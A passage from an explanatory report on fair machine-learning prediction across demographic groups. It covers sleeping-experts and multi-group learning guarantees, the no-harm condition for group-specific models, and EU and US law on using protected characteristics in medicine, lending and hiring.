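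A stronger learner can also break the equality. Some learners are guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best sequence of advisers that switches only a few times. Suppose that for each of 1,000 patients in group A, whichever adviser the learner favors is wrong, and each adviser makes 500 mistakes in total. In group B, the first adviser is wrong for the first 500 patients and the second is wrong for the next 500. Any learner makes at least 500 mistakes on group A. Multiplicative weights also makes about 500 on group B, because it takes the whole second stretch to change advisers. A learner that adapts quickly makes almost none on group B. Multiplicative weights keeps the groups equal here only by making more mistakes on group B, which doesn't help group A.

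Blum and Lykouris (2019), in *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*, object to requiring equal error rates in medicine, where it could mean deliberately giving majority patients worse treatment because there is too little data on a minority. Error rates can also be equal when decisions openly discriminate. If half the applicants in each of two groups are qualified, a college that admits everyone from one group and nobody from the other has a 50% error rate in both.

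The result of Blum and colleagues also assumes that every adviser is about equally accurate in each group, which is false when advisers have local expertise. With advisers A and B from the earlier sections, separate learners would settle on A for majority patients, with a 5% error rate, and B for minority patients, with a 10% error rate. These rates are unequal, but each group would get the best single adviser for it, which is the kind of guarantee that Blum and Lykouris aim for.

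### When a patient belongs to several groups

Using a separate learner for each group requires every patient to belong to exactly one group. A 70-year-old woman belongs to both the women's group and the older patients' group, and the two learners may disagree about her. A system could instead run a learner for every combination of groups, but ten yes-or-no characteristics give 1,024 combinations, most with few patients. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (Sun, Chzhen and colleagues, 2026) proves that training a separate rule for each combination performs poorly when there are many groups.

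The best rules for two groups can conflict where the groups overlap. Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk*, give an example that we can recast with three equally common kinds of patient:

| Patients | Share who are ill |
|---|---|
| Women under 65 | 1/2 |
| Women 65 and over | 2/3 |
| Men 65 and over | 0 |

Only two rules are available, "everyone is ill" and "everyone is healthy". The first has the lower error rate for women (42%), and the second has the lower error rate for patients 65 and over (33%). The system can still match or beat both error rates by answering "ill" for all women and "healthy" for men 65 and over. It is then wrong about 42% of women and 17% of patients 65 and over.

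Such a compromise may not exist if the measure is something other than the number of errors. Blum and Lykouris consider the average of the false negative and false positive rates. Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 members each and share 200 of them. Everyone who is only in A is ill, and everyone who is only in B is healthy. Half of the shared members are ill, but nothing distinguishes them from the healthy half.

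If the system labels all the shared members healthy, it misses 100 of group A's 900 ill members and raises no false alarms in A, so the average of A's false negative and false positive rates is 5.6%. Group B gets the same average if the system labels them all ill. All of A's healthy members and all of B's ill members are in the overlap, so if the system labels shared members ill with probability p, A's false positive rate is p and B's false negative rate is 1 − p. At least one of these rates is 50% or more, so at least one group's average is 25% or more. A simple count of errors avoids this conflict because a mistake about a shared member counts equally for both groups.

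### Advisers that sleep outside their group

Blum and Lykouris solve the overlap problem with a method called sleeping experts. It treats each pair of an adviser and a group, such as "adviser B for women", as a separate expert. The pair is awake when a patient belongs to its group and asleep otherwise, and its regret counts only the cases when it was awake:

regret = system's errors on the group − adviser's errors on the group.

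One version, which Okoroafor (2026) uses in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, multiplies each awake pair's weight by

1 + η × (system's expected error − adviser's error),

where η sets the speed of learning. Suppose three pairs are awake for a 70-year-old woman: "A for everyone" with weight 0.5, "A for women" with 0.2 and "B for patients over 65" with 0.3. Adviser A answers "healthy" and B answers "ill". The system follows a pair chosen at random in proportion to the weights, so it has a 70% chance of answering "healthy". If she turns out to be ill and η is 0.1, B's pair gains 7% and each of A's pairs loses 3%. The weight of "B for men" stays the same. A pair whose adviser beats the system on its group therefore gains weight until the system has nearly caught up with it.

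With good algorithms of this type, regret on a group with T cases is at most about √(T ln N), ignoring constants, where N is the number of pairs. With 1,000 pairs, this allows about 260 extra errors in a group with 10,000 cases, or 2.6%. In a group with 100 cases, it allows about 26, or 26%, which is a weak guarantee. The bound holds for all groups at once, regardless of how much they overlap or the order in which cases arrive.

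This calculation assumes that the system learns the right answer every time. Blum and Lykouris also study a form of partial feedback in which a bank, for example, learns whether someone repays only if it makes the loan. They give three algorithms, none of which is always best. Take a million cases, ten groups and one group with 1% of the cases. The table leaves out constants and a logarithmic factor:

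| Method | Bound on the small group's extra errors | As a share of its cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer always visible | 100 | 1% |
| One exploration in every 100 cases, whoever they are | 1,000 | 10% |
| Separate learner for each combination of groups | 4,700 | 47% |
| Exploration that adapts to each group's size | 10,000 | 100% |

The last bound is too loose to be informative at this size. It tightens relative to the size of the group as more cases arrive, but slowly. A schedule that ignores groups explores only about 100 of the small group's 10,000 cases, so most of what the system learns is about people outside the group.

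Algorithms for sleeping experts can also make too little use of an adviser who is good for only part of a group. In another example from Blum and Lykouris, one adviser is always right about an easy half of the population and always wrong about the difficult half. A second adviser is wrong about 20% of everyone, and a third, available only for the difficult half, is wrong about 20% there. The best combination uses the first adviser for the easy half and the third for the difficult half, which gives an overall error rate of 10%. But because the first adviser is wrong about 50% of the whole population, a standard algorithm often follows the second even on the easy half, and the overall error rate is at least 15%. Removing the second adviser would reduce it to 10%.

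The algorithm's guarantee holds, since 15% is below the second adviser's 20%. But the algorithm gives each adviser one weight for the whole population, so within a listed group it has the same problem as a system that ignores groups. Listing the easy half as its own group would fix this.

### One predictor for every group

Multi-group learning asks for the same kind of guarantee from a predictor trained on past cases. Let H be the available rules, which can be advisers or models, and let L(f | g) be the error rate of predictor f in group g. The goal is

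L(f | g) ≤ min over h in H of L(h | g) + ε, for every group g.

The predictor's error rate in each group may thus be at most ε higher than that of the best rule for that group. With advisers A and B and ε = 5%, it may be wrong about at most 10% of majority patients and 15% of minority patients.

Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, turn this into a sleeping-experts problem. Their algorithm goes through past patients one at a time and saves the weights at every step. For a new patient, it picks a saved step at random, draws one of the pairs awake for that patient with probability proportional to the pair's weight at that step, and follows that pair's rule. The excess error in a group with m training cases is roughly √(ln(rules × groups)/m). Because the error depends only on the logarithm of the number of groups, checking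 a million groups instead of a thousand requires at most twice as much data.

Tosh and Hsu also give a simpler method, which builds a list of instructions starting with the best overall rule, here "follow A". It repeatedly looks for a group and a rule that would clearly improve on the current list and puts that pair at the front, giving a list such as "for minority patients, follow B; otherwise, follow A". The search stops when no pair offers enough improvement. This must happen eventually, because each addition lowers the overall error on the training cases. If every group contains at least 1% of cases and each addition lowers that group's error by at least 5 percentage points, overall error falls by at least 0.05 points each time. Starting from A's 8.5%, there can be at most 170 additions. A doctor can read such a list, but the proof requires much more data than the one for sleeping experts.

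### The cost in data and computing

The sleeping-experts method keeps a weight for every pair of group and rule, which is impossible when there are too many groups, such as all those that a small decision tree can describe. In October 2026, Okoroafor showed how to avoid keeping all these weights without more data. The algorithm uses an ordinary learning program to search for the group and rule that would most improve on the system's past decisions. Random noise varies the search, so repeated runs produce many different pairs. For each patient, the system follows a randomly chosen pair whose group includes that patient. On average it does no worse than these pairs, because it always follows one of them.

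The amount of data needed depends on how rich the classes of groups and rules are. The usual measure of richness is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that a class can divide into two sets in every possible way. It is 1 for rules of the form "ill if older than some age". If d is the sum of the VC dimensions of the groups and the rules, Okoroafor's algorithm needs about d/ε² cases, ignoring constants and logarithms. Under mild conditions, no algorithm can use substantially fewer.

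Here, though, ε limits the excess error multiplied by the group's share of the population. To keep the excess error of a 1% group to 5 percentage points, ε has to be 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. The number of cases is then 4 million times d. If each case belongs to only a few groups and software can list them, a different algorithm needs about 40,000 times the richness of the rules alone. The table compares these with two other methods, where γ is the group's share and ε is now the excess error within the group:

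| Setting | Cases needed, in proportion to | For γ = 1% and ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| List of instructions | 1/(γ²ε³) | 80 million |
| Rich classes of groups, general bound | 1/(γ²ε²) | 4 million |
| Few listed groups per case | 1/(γε²) | 40,000 |
| Few listed groups per case, perfect rule in each group | 1/(γε) | 2,000 |

These numbers still have to be multiplied by constants and by the richness of the classes, so they are not sample sizes for a real hospital. Out of 40,000 cases, 400 come from the 1% group, about as many as it would take to train a rule for that group alone. Out of 4 million cases, 40,000 come from that group. Tosh and Hsu's sleeping-experts method already achieves the smaller total, 40,000 cases, for finite lists of groups and rules. It is an open question whether an efficient algorithm can do so for rich classes.

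The difference in computing is even larger. In the general case, the factor for the number of searches is about 16 trillion, which is efficient only in theory. Each search looks for the best combination of a group and a rule, which can be intractable even when finding either one separately is easy. But suppose groups are defined by any combination of five recorded characteristics, such as "women" or "women over 65 with diabetes". Each patient then belongs to 32 groups, and at most 3,200 groups can contain 1% of patients or more. The algorithm finds the common groups in a sample, trains one rule for each (at most 6,400 rules) and combines the rules with sleeping experts.

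Most of these methods use a random predictor, so the same patient could get different answers on different days. For the general case, Okoroafor also gives a version that always returns the same answer for the same patient, provided that software can put the cases in a fixed order.

### Groups that need fewer cases

The last row of the cost table applies when each group has a perfect rule, which may differ from group to group. The excess error then falls in proportion to 1/m instead of 1/√m. Ignoring constants, the excess error with 400 cases would be 0.25% instead of 5%. Ardeshir and colleagues extend this faster rate to infinite families of groups, but show that their direct method for finding a suitable predictor is computationally intractable. They suggest training a rule for each group and combining the rules.

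Perfect rules are rare in medicine, but Sun and colleagues show that a weaker condition is enough for fast learning. A group meets this condition if, for example, every patient's probability of illness is below 30% or above 70% and one of the available rules makes the best possible prediction for each patient. A single predictor learns quickly in the groups that meet the condition and at the usual rate in the others, without requiring information about which groups meet it.

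Another sufficient condition is that the group's best rule clearly beats every rule that differs from it, in each combination of memberships within the group. Sun and colleagues prove that a clear lead on average across the whole group may not be enough. For example, a rule for women could have a large lead among younger women and almost none among older women. The predictor would then still need many cases to learn which rule to follow for older women.

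### Multicalibration

Multicalibration is a related guarantee for predicted probabilities. Among the members of any listed group who get a prediction of 30%, about 30% should turn out to be ill. This prevents overconfidence in one group from cancelling out underconfidence in another. But it doesn't ensure useful predictions. If 10% of every listed group is ill, a system that gives everyone a 10% risk is multicalibrated but can't tell the ill from the healthy. That system would fail the multi-group learning guarantee if some available rule could tell them apart.

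A companion paper, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026), finds that computing limits increase the number of cases needed for multicalibration, though not for multi-group learning. With an error of 5% and a VC dimension of 100, and again ignoring constants and logarithms, an algorithm that relies on an ordinary learning program needs about 800,000 cases, while one with unlimited computing power needs about 48,000. The paper also shows that, for some classes of groups, training a multicalibrated predictor is computationally easier than measuring how far an existing predictor is from being multicalibrated.

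### When every adviser is poor

Multi-group learning compares each group's errors with those of the best available rule for that group, so a group can still have a high error rate if every available rule is inaccurate for it. Suppose a hospital has adviser A but not B, and A is wrong about 5% of majority patients and 40% of minority patients. With ε = 5%, a system that is wrong about 10% of the majority and 45% of the minority satisfies the guarantee in both groups. If all of a hospital's advisers learned mainly from light skin, patients with dark skin can expect only about the accuracy that the best of those advisers has for them.

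If the advisers make different mistakes on a group, adding a vote among them to the list of rules can raise the standard for that group. If they all make the same mistakes, the hospital needs an adviser with different training or better information. Blum and Lykouris point out that the sleeping experts method can add such an adviser at any time by treating it as having been asleep until then. The group's guarantee then includes the new adviser for all later cases, but it doesn't make up for the earlier errors.

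## Whether to use protected characteristics when choosing an adviser

Most methods in the previous section look up a patient's groups before choosing which adviser to follow. When race, sex or age defines those groups, people disagree about whether software should do this. In the earlier example of advisers A and B, a hospital that follows B for minority patients lowers their error rate from 40% to 10%. But the hospital has to record who belongs to the minority, and two patients with identical symptoms may get different advice because they belong to different groups.

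### Separate models and the no-harm condition

The most direct way to use group membership is to train a separate model for each group. Ustun, Liu and Parkes proposed in 2019 that such models should leave no group worse off than a shared model would. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, state two conditions. Let h₀ be a shared model trained without group membership, let h_g be the model for people who report group g, and let R_g be the error rate in that group. For every group g and every other group g′,

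R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h₀) and R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h_g′).

So no group loses accuracy by revealing its membership, and none would gain accuracy by claiming to belong to another. Patients who want accurate predictions then have no reason to lie about their group on a form. Both conditions concern group averages, so some individuals can still get less accurate predictions.

Whether an arrangement does harm depends on what it replaces. Following A for the majority and B for the minority harms neither group if the hospital previously followed A for everyone. If it previously used the vote of A, B and C, and their errors were independent, the change raises accuracy for the minority from 79.2% to 90% but lowers it for the majority from 98.3% to 95%. Keeping the vote for the majority and using B for the minority avoids this loss. A change that harms neither group can still widen the gap between them, for example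 by raising accuracy from 95% to 99% for the majority and from 60% to 61% for the minority.

### Groups that lost accuracy

Group membership can make a model more accurate overall and less accurate for some groups. Suriyakumar and colleagues trained a model to screen 1,152 patients for sleep apnea, with and without their sex and age group. These are its error rates on the training data, and the same kind of harm also appeared on test data:

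| Group | Patients | Without sex and age | With sex and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

One cause is that a simple model adds a fixed amount to the risk for being young and another for being female, so it can't represent a risk for young women that differs from the sum of the two. In an extreme example from the same paper, all the young men and older women are ill, and all the young women and older men are healthy. The best model of this kind flags everyone except the older men. It makes 24 errors on 101 people, compared with the shared model's 50, but all 24 are on young women, whom the shared model judged correctly.

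Separate models avoid this problem, but each has less data to learn from. On records of 25,366 intensive-care patients, separate models had an overall error rate 3.2 percentage points lower than a shared model. The largest fall for any group was 20.8 points, and the largest rise was 0.6. On another dataset, with 7,797 patients grouped by age and HIV status, the overall error rate fell by 0.4 points, but one group's rose by 23.3. No technique the researchers tried avoided harm on all six clinical datasets. Some of the harms may be due to chance, because the researchers tested many groups at a 10% significance level.

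They also predicted deaths among 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury. Including race and sex lowered overall error by 1.4 points but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men and 1.9 for men in the "other" racial category. Men in that category would have received more accurate predictions if they had reported a different race. Separate models appeared to lower the error rate for Black patients, by 33 points for women and 16 for men compared with the shared model. These estimates are rough because the test set held only a fifth of the patients, or about 413 people in six groups, but they suggest that adding race to a model and training a model for each race can have opposite effects on the same people.

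### How FairSDE chooses between a group's model and a shared one

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts*, train a model for each group but use it only if it passes a comparison with a shared model. In their method, FairSDE, a network first turns each medical image into a list of numbers. FairSDE trains this network so that a second network can tell the patient's group from the numbers, whereas some fairness methods train such a network to hide the group. It also learns a typical list for each combination of group and diagnosis, such as "over 60, malignant", and pulls each image's numbers towards the matching list and away from the others. A separate simple classifier for each group then makes a diagnosis from these numbers.

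The choice of model relies on validation data, meaning cases kept out of training. A greedy rule gives each group whichever model scores higher. An alternative rule minimizes

Δ − λ Σ pₐαₐ,

where αₐ is the accuracy in group a, pₐ is the group's share of the population, Δ is the largest difference in accuracy between groups, and λ sets how much overall accuracy counts. It can't give a group a model that scored below the shared one, but it can withhold a better model. In one run on eye scans, both sexes did better with their own models. The alternative rule gave one sex the shared model anyway, which reduced the gap in AUC from 0.95 points to 0.15 (with AUC on a scale of 0 to 100). That satisfies the no-harm condition, although those patients could have had a better model.

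The medical tests covered skin lesions, 51,450 chest X-rays, and eye scans of 3,300 people for glaucoma. These are averages over three runs:

| Images | Groups | Lowest group AUC, shared model | Lowest group AUC, FairSDE | Gap, shared model | Gap, FairSDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Sex | 82.8 | 83.5 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Skin lesions | Age | 75.1 | 76.0 | 13.1 | 12.2 |
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 81.5 | 81.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
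| Chest X-rays | Race | 81.7 | 82.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Eye scans | Sex | 80.5 | 81.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Eye scans | Race | 78.1 | 78.6 | 6.6 | 6.1 |

Every row improved by less than one point. For eye scans by race, the gain was smaller than the variation between runs. The large age gap for skin lesions barely changed. In the eye-scan row for sex, the 81.2 came from the greedy rule and the gap of 1.8 came from the alternative rule, so neither rule achieved both.

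A simpler method, which used separate classifiers without the specially trained numbers, did better than FairSDE on eye scans. It raised the lowest AUC of any group to 84.2 by sex and 80.4 by race. On skin lesions, it did worse than the shared model. Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to the balance of the data. The eye scans included equal numbers of Asian, Black and white patients, so none of these groups was a minority.

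### Small groups and the choice of model

The eye-scan experiments had 300 validation images, or about 100 for each racial group. Test results show that the greedy rule sometimes made the wrong choice between a separate model for one sex and the shared model. In the first run, it gave one sex its own model, which scored 83.7 on the test images, when the shared model would have scored 83.8. In the second, it kept the shared model for the other sex and missed a gain of 0.4 points. These mistakes are tiny, but they show that a choice that passes the no-harm test on validation data can still fail it on new patients. Failure is more likely if the new patients differ from those in the validation data.

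Suppose the shared model is right for 80% of a group and the group's own model for 77%, and exactly one of them is right in 15% of cases. With 20 validation cases, the worse model will score higher about a quarter of the time. With 100 cases this happens about 18% of the time, and with 1,000 less than 1%. If a tenth of a 10,000-image dataset is set aside for validation, a 2% minority will have only 20 validation cases.

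Large differences are much easier to detect. Adviser B is 30 percentage points more accurate than A for minority patients, and if their errors are independent, B will do better than A in a sample of 20 cases about 98% of the time. A hospital could therefore switch advisers only when the lead is clear, though it would then miss smaller improvements.

When the group's model has to be trained as well as chosen, the theory demands more data. Suriyakumar and colleagues prove that a measured gain of ε is real with probability 1 − δ if the group has at least

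[4D ln(2n/D + 1) + ln(8/δ)]/ε²

cases, where n is the group's size and D is the VC dimension from the previous section. With D = 1 and δ = 5%, a 30-point gain requires about 350 cases and a 5-point gain about 18,900. This is a worst-case calculation, and real models often need less.

### Equal results that leave everyone worse off

A hospital that doesn't want to use group membership in its decisions could instead train one model under a rule that penalizes unequal error rates. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) tested several methods for making image classifiers fairer on photographs of celebrities, with sex as the protected characteristic. The existing methods generally narrowed the gap in true positive rates but lowered accuracy for both groups. Philosophers call equalizing by harming the better-off "leveling down", and this result was more extreme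 because the group that was already worse off also lost accuracy.

The explanation splits error into bias, variance and noise. A large network can classify almost every training image correctly, so both groups have almost no errors on those images and the network already satisfies a rule that demands equal error rates. The gap appears on new images and comes mainly from variance, which the rule doesn't measure. Anything that makes the network worse can narrow the gap, because random guessing produces equal true positive rates. If the rates fall from 90% and 80% to 70% in both groups, they become equal, but more people in each group get a wrong answer.

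Tan and colleagues found a similar case in medicine. One method cut the gap between the sexes on skin lesions from 2.8 points to 0.8 but also lowered the AUC of the worse-off sex from 82.8 to 81.8. On eye scans, however, a method that hides patients' sex from the model narrowed the gap without leveling down, raising the lower AUC from 80.5 to 81.8.

Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a model by its accuracy on the worst-off group and collecting more data from that group. When they added synthetic photographs for whichever of four groups was doing worst, the lowest group accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points. In a smaller experiment with two groups, the lowest accuracy rose slightly but the gap in true positive rates grew from 23.2 to 25.0 points, so an auditor who looked only at the gap would have rejected the improvement.

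### Other features and proxies

A system can also choose advisers by features that aren't protected. This works best when the feature causes the errors. The earlier study of enlarged hearts found that a model missed more of them in X-rays taken from front to back, so a hospital could use another adviser for those X-rays, whatever the patient's race. Skin tone distorts oximeter readings, and measuring it with an instrument is more precise than asking for a patient's race. However, color is also a protected characteristic in the United States.

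Other features help only because they indicate which group a person belongs to. Suppose a hospital uses patients' postcodes instead of their ethnicity, and certain postcodes contain 80% of minority patients and 5% of majority patients. If a tenth of all patients belong to the minority, they make up 64% of the patients in those postcodes. Following B there raises the minority's accuracy from 60% to 84%, compared with 90% if the hospital used ethnicity itself, and lowers the majority's from 95% to 94.5%. If the postcodes contained only 40% of minority patients and 20% of majority patients, the minority's share there would be 18%. That is below the 25% at which B becomes the better choice, so the hospital would follow A everywhere and the minority's accuracy would stay at 60%.

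The postcode is a proxy for group membership. We can check this by comparing advisers A and B within each group. Among minority patients B is better by 30 points in every postcode, and among majority patients A is better by 10, so the postcode doesn't help to choose between them once the group is known. An X-ray's angle would still help within each group. But this comparison requires recording group membership for at least some patients.

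Removing race from the records doesn't necessarily prevent a model from using it. Suriyakumar and colleagues cite research showing that redacted clinical notes and heavily filtered medical images can still reveal race. Software that learns its own regions could find a proxy for race without anyone intending it.

### Auditing with group data and deciding with it

An audit uses group membership to compare error rates. The hospital can then replace a weak adviser for everybody, collect more data or add a blood test, without making anyone's treatment depend on their recorded race. Training can use group labels in the same way, as group DRO does. Suriyakumar and colleagues would include race in a clinical model only with evidence that it helps, but they think hospitals need to collect it anyway to measure performance. They recommend telling patients why it is collected.

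European law makes a similar distinction. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced Article 10(5) of the AI Act, which let providers (developers) of high-risk AI systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Its replacement, Article 4a, extends this permission to deployers (the organizations that use such systems) and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models.

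The processing must be strictly necessary, and the organization must be unable to do the same work with other data, including synthetic or anonymized data. It must restrict access and reuse, keep the data from other parties, and record why it needed them. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The article permits the newly included organizations to do this work but doesn't require it.

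The permission covers "special categories" of data. The list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* includes racial or ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. Ordinary data protection law still applies to sex and age.

Article 4a fits an audit much better than a system that looks up every new patient's ethnicity. Such a system would need the data for as long as it ran, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to delete them. A hospital would probably need another legal basis, even if choosing advisers by ethnicity arguably corrects a bias. Permission to process the data would also leave open whether discrimination law allows the hospital to treat patients differently.

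EU data protection authorities had asked in January 2026 for the processing to remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, the National Law Review reported. The final text keeps that standard, but the digital rights network EDRi argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the amendment weakens or complicates the safeguards.

### Credit and hiring in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating based on race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds, in any aspect of a credit transaction. A lender that used an applicant's race to choose which model to apply would therefore take a serious legal risk, even if the choice made its decisions more accurate.

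The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) changed the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in April 2026. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) provides that the act doesn't authorize disparate-impact liability, which covers neutral practices with unjustified unequal effects. The rule also restricts special purpose credit programs, which let lenders reserve credit for a disadvantaged class of people. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to define that class, according to the summary in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The changes took effect on July 21, 2026, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

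Lenders therefore have less federal pressure to look for unequal effects and less freedom to use group membership to correct them. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). This is the second challenge, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

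States can take the opposite approach, as New Jersey did when it adopted its own disparate-impact rule. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block the rule, arguing that it pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A lender could avoid this conflict if it could remove the disparity by using an adviser that is better for everyone, or by choosing the adviser based on a feature that causes the errors.

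In hiring, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act restricts both approaches. It forbids employers to treat applicants differently by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, and since 1991 it has barred them from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs on those grounds. A separate screening model for each race would be hard to reconcile with these rules. The Supreme Court held in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* that Title VII allows disparate-impact claims, and a plurality of the Court later took the same view of the federal law on age discrimination in employment. A 2025 executive order tells agencies to avoid using disparate-impact liability as far as possible, but it can't overturn *Griggs*.

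### The strongest case on each side

Supporters of using group membership can argue that ignoring it favours the majority, because a hospital that follows A for everyone has chosen the adviser that suits them. Switching to B for minority patients helps those patients without making anyone else worse off. Most patients would presumably want that if they knew the figures, and the hospital could let them decide whether to reveal their group. Doctors already take age, sex and ethnicity into account, as Tan and colleagues note. Using proxies for group membership instead would give some minority patients the wrong adviser and hide what the hospital was doing.

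Opponents can reply that real hospitals rarely have figures as clear as those for A and B. Racial categories are crude, and someone of mixed ancestry may get an adviser chosen for people unlike them. The smallest groups have the most to gain from a separate model, but there is little data to show that it would be safe for them. Race may also stand in for poverty or poor access to care, and a model that adjusts for it can distract from those causes, a danger Suriyakumar and colleagues describe as a "smoke screen". A database of sensitive characteristics can also leak, and a later owner can use it to exclude the people it was meant to help.

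The case for using group membership is stronger in diagnosis than in lending or hiring because patients generally want an accurate answer. A loan applicant wants approval even if the prediction is wrong, and a job given to one applicant is unavailable to another. Using group membership can also give equally able applicants different scores, as in Khani and Liang's example. A rejected applicant could reasonably object to this difference even if the system made fewer mistakes for every group.
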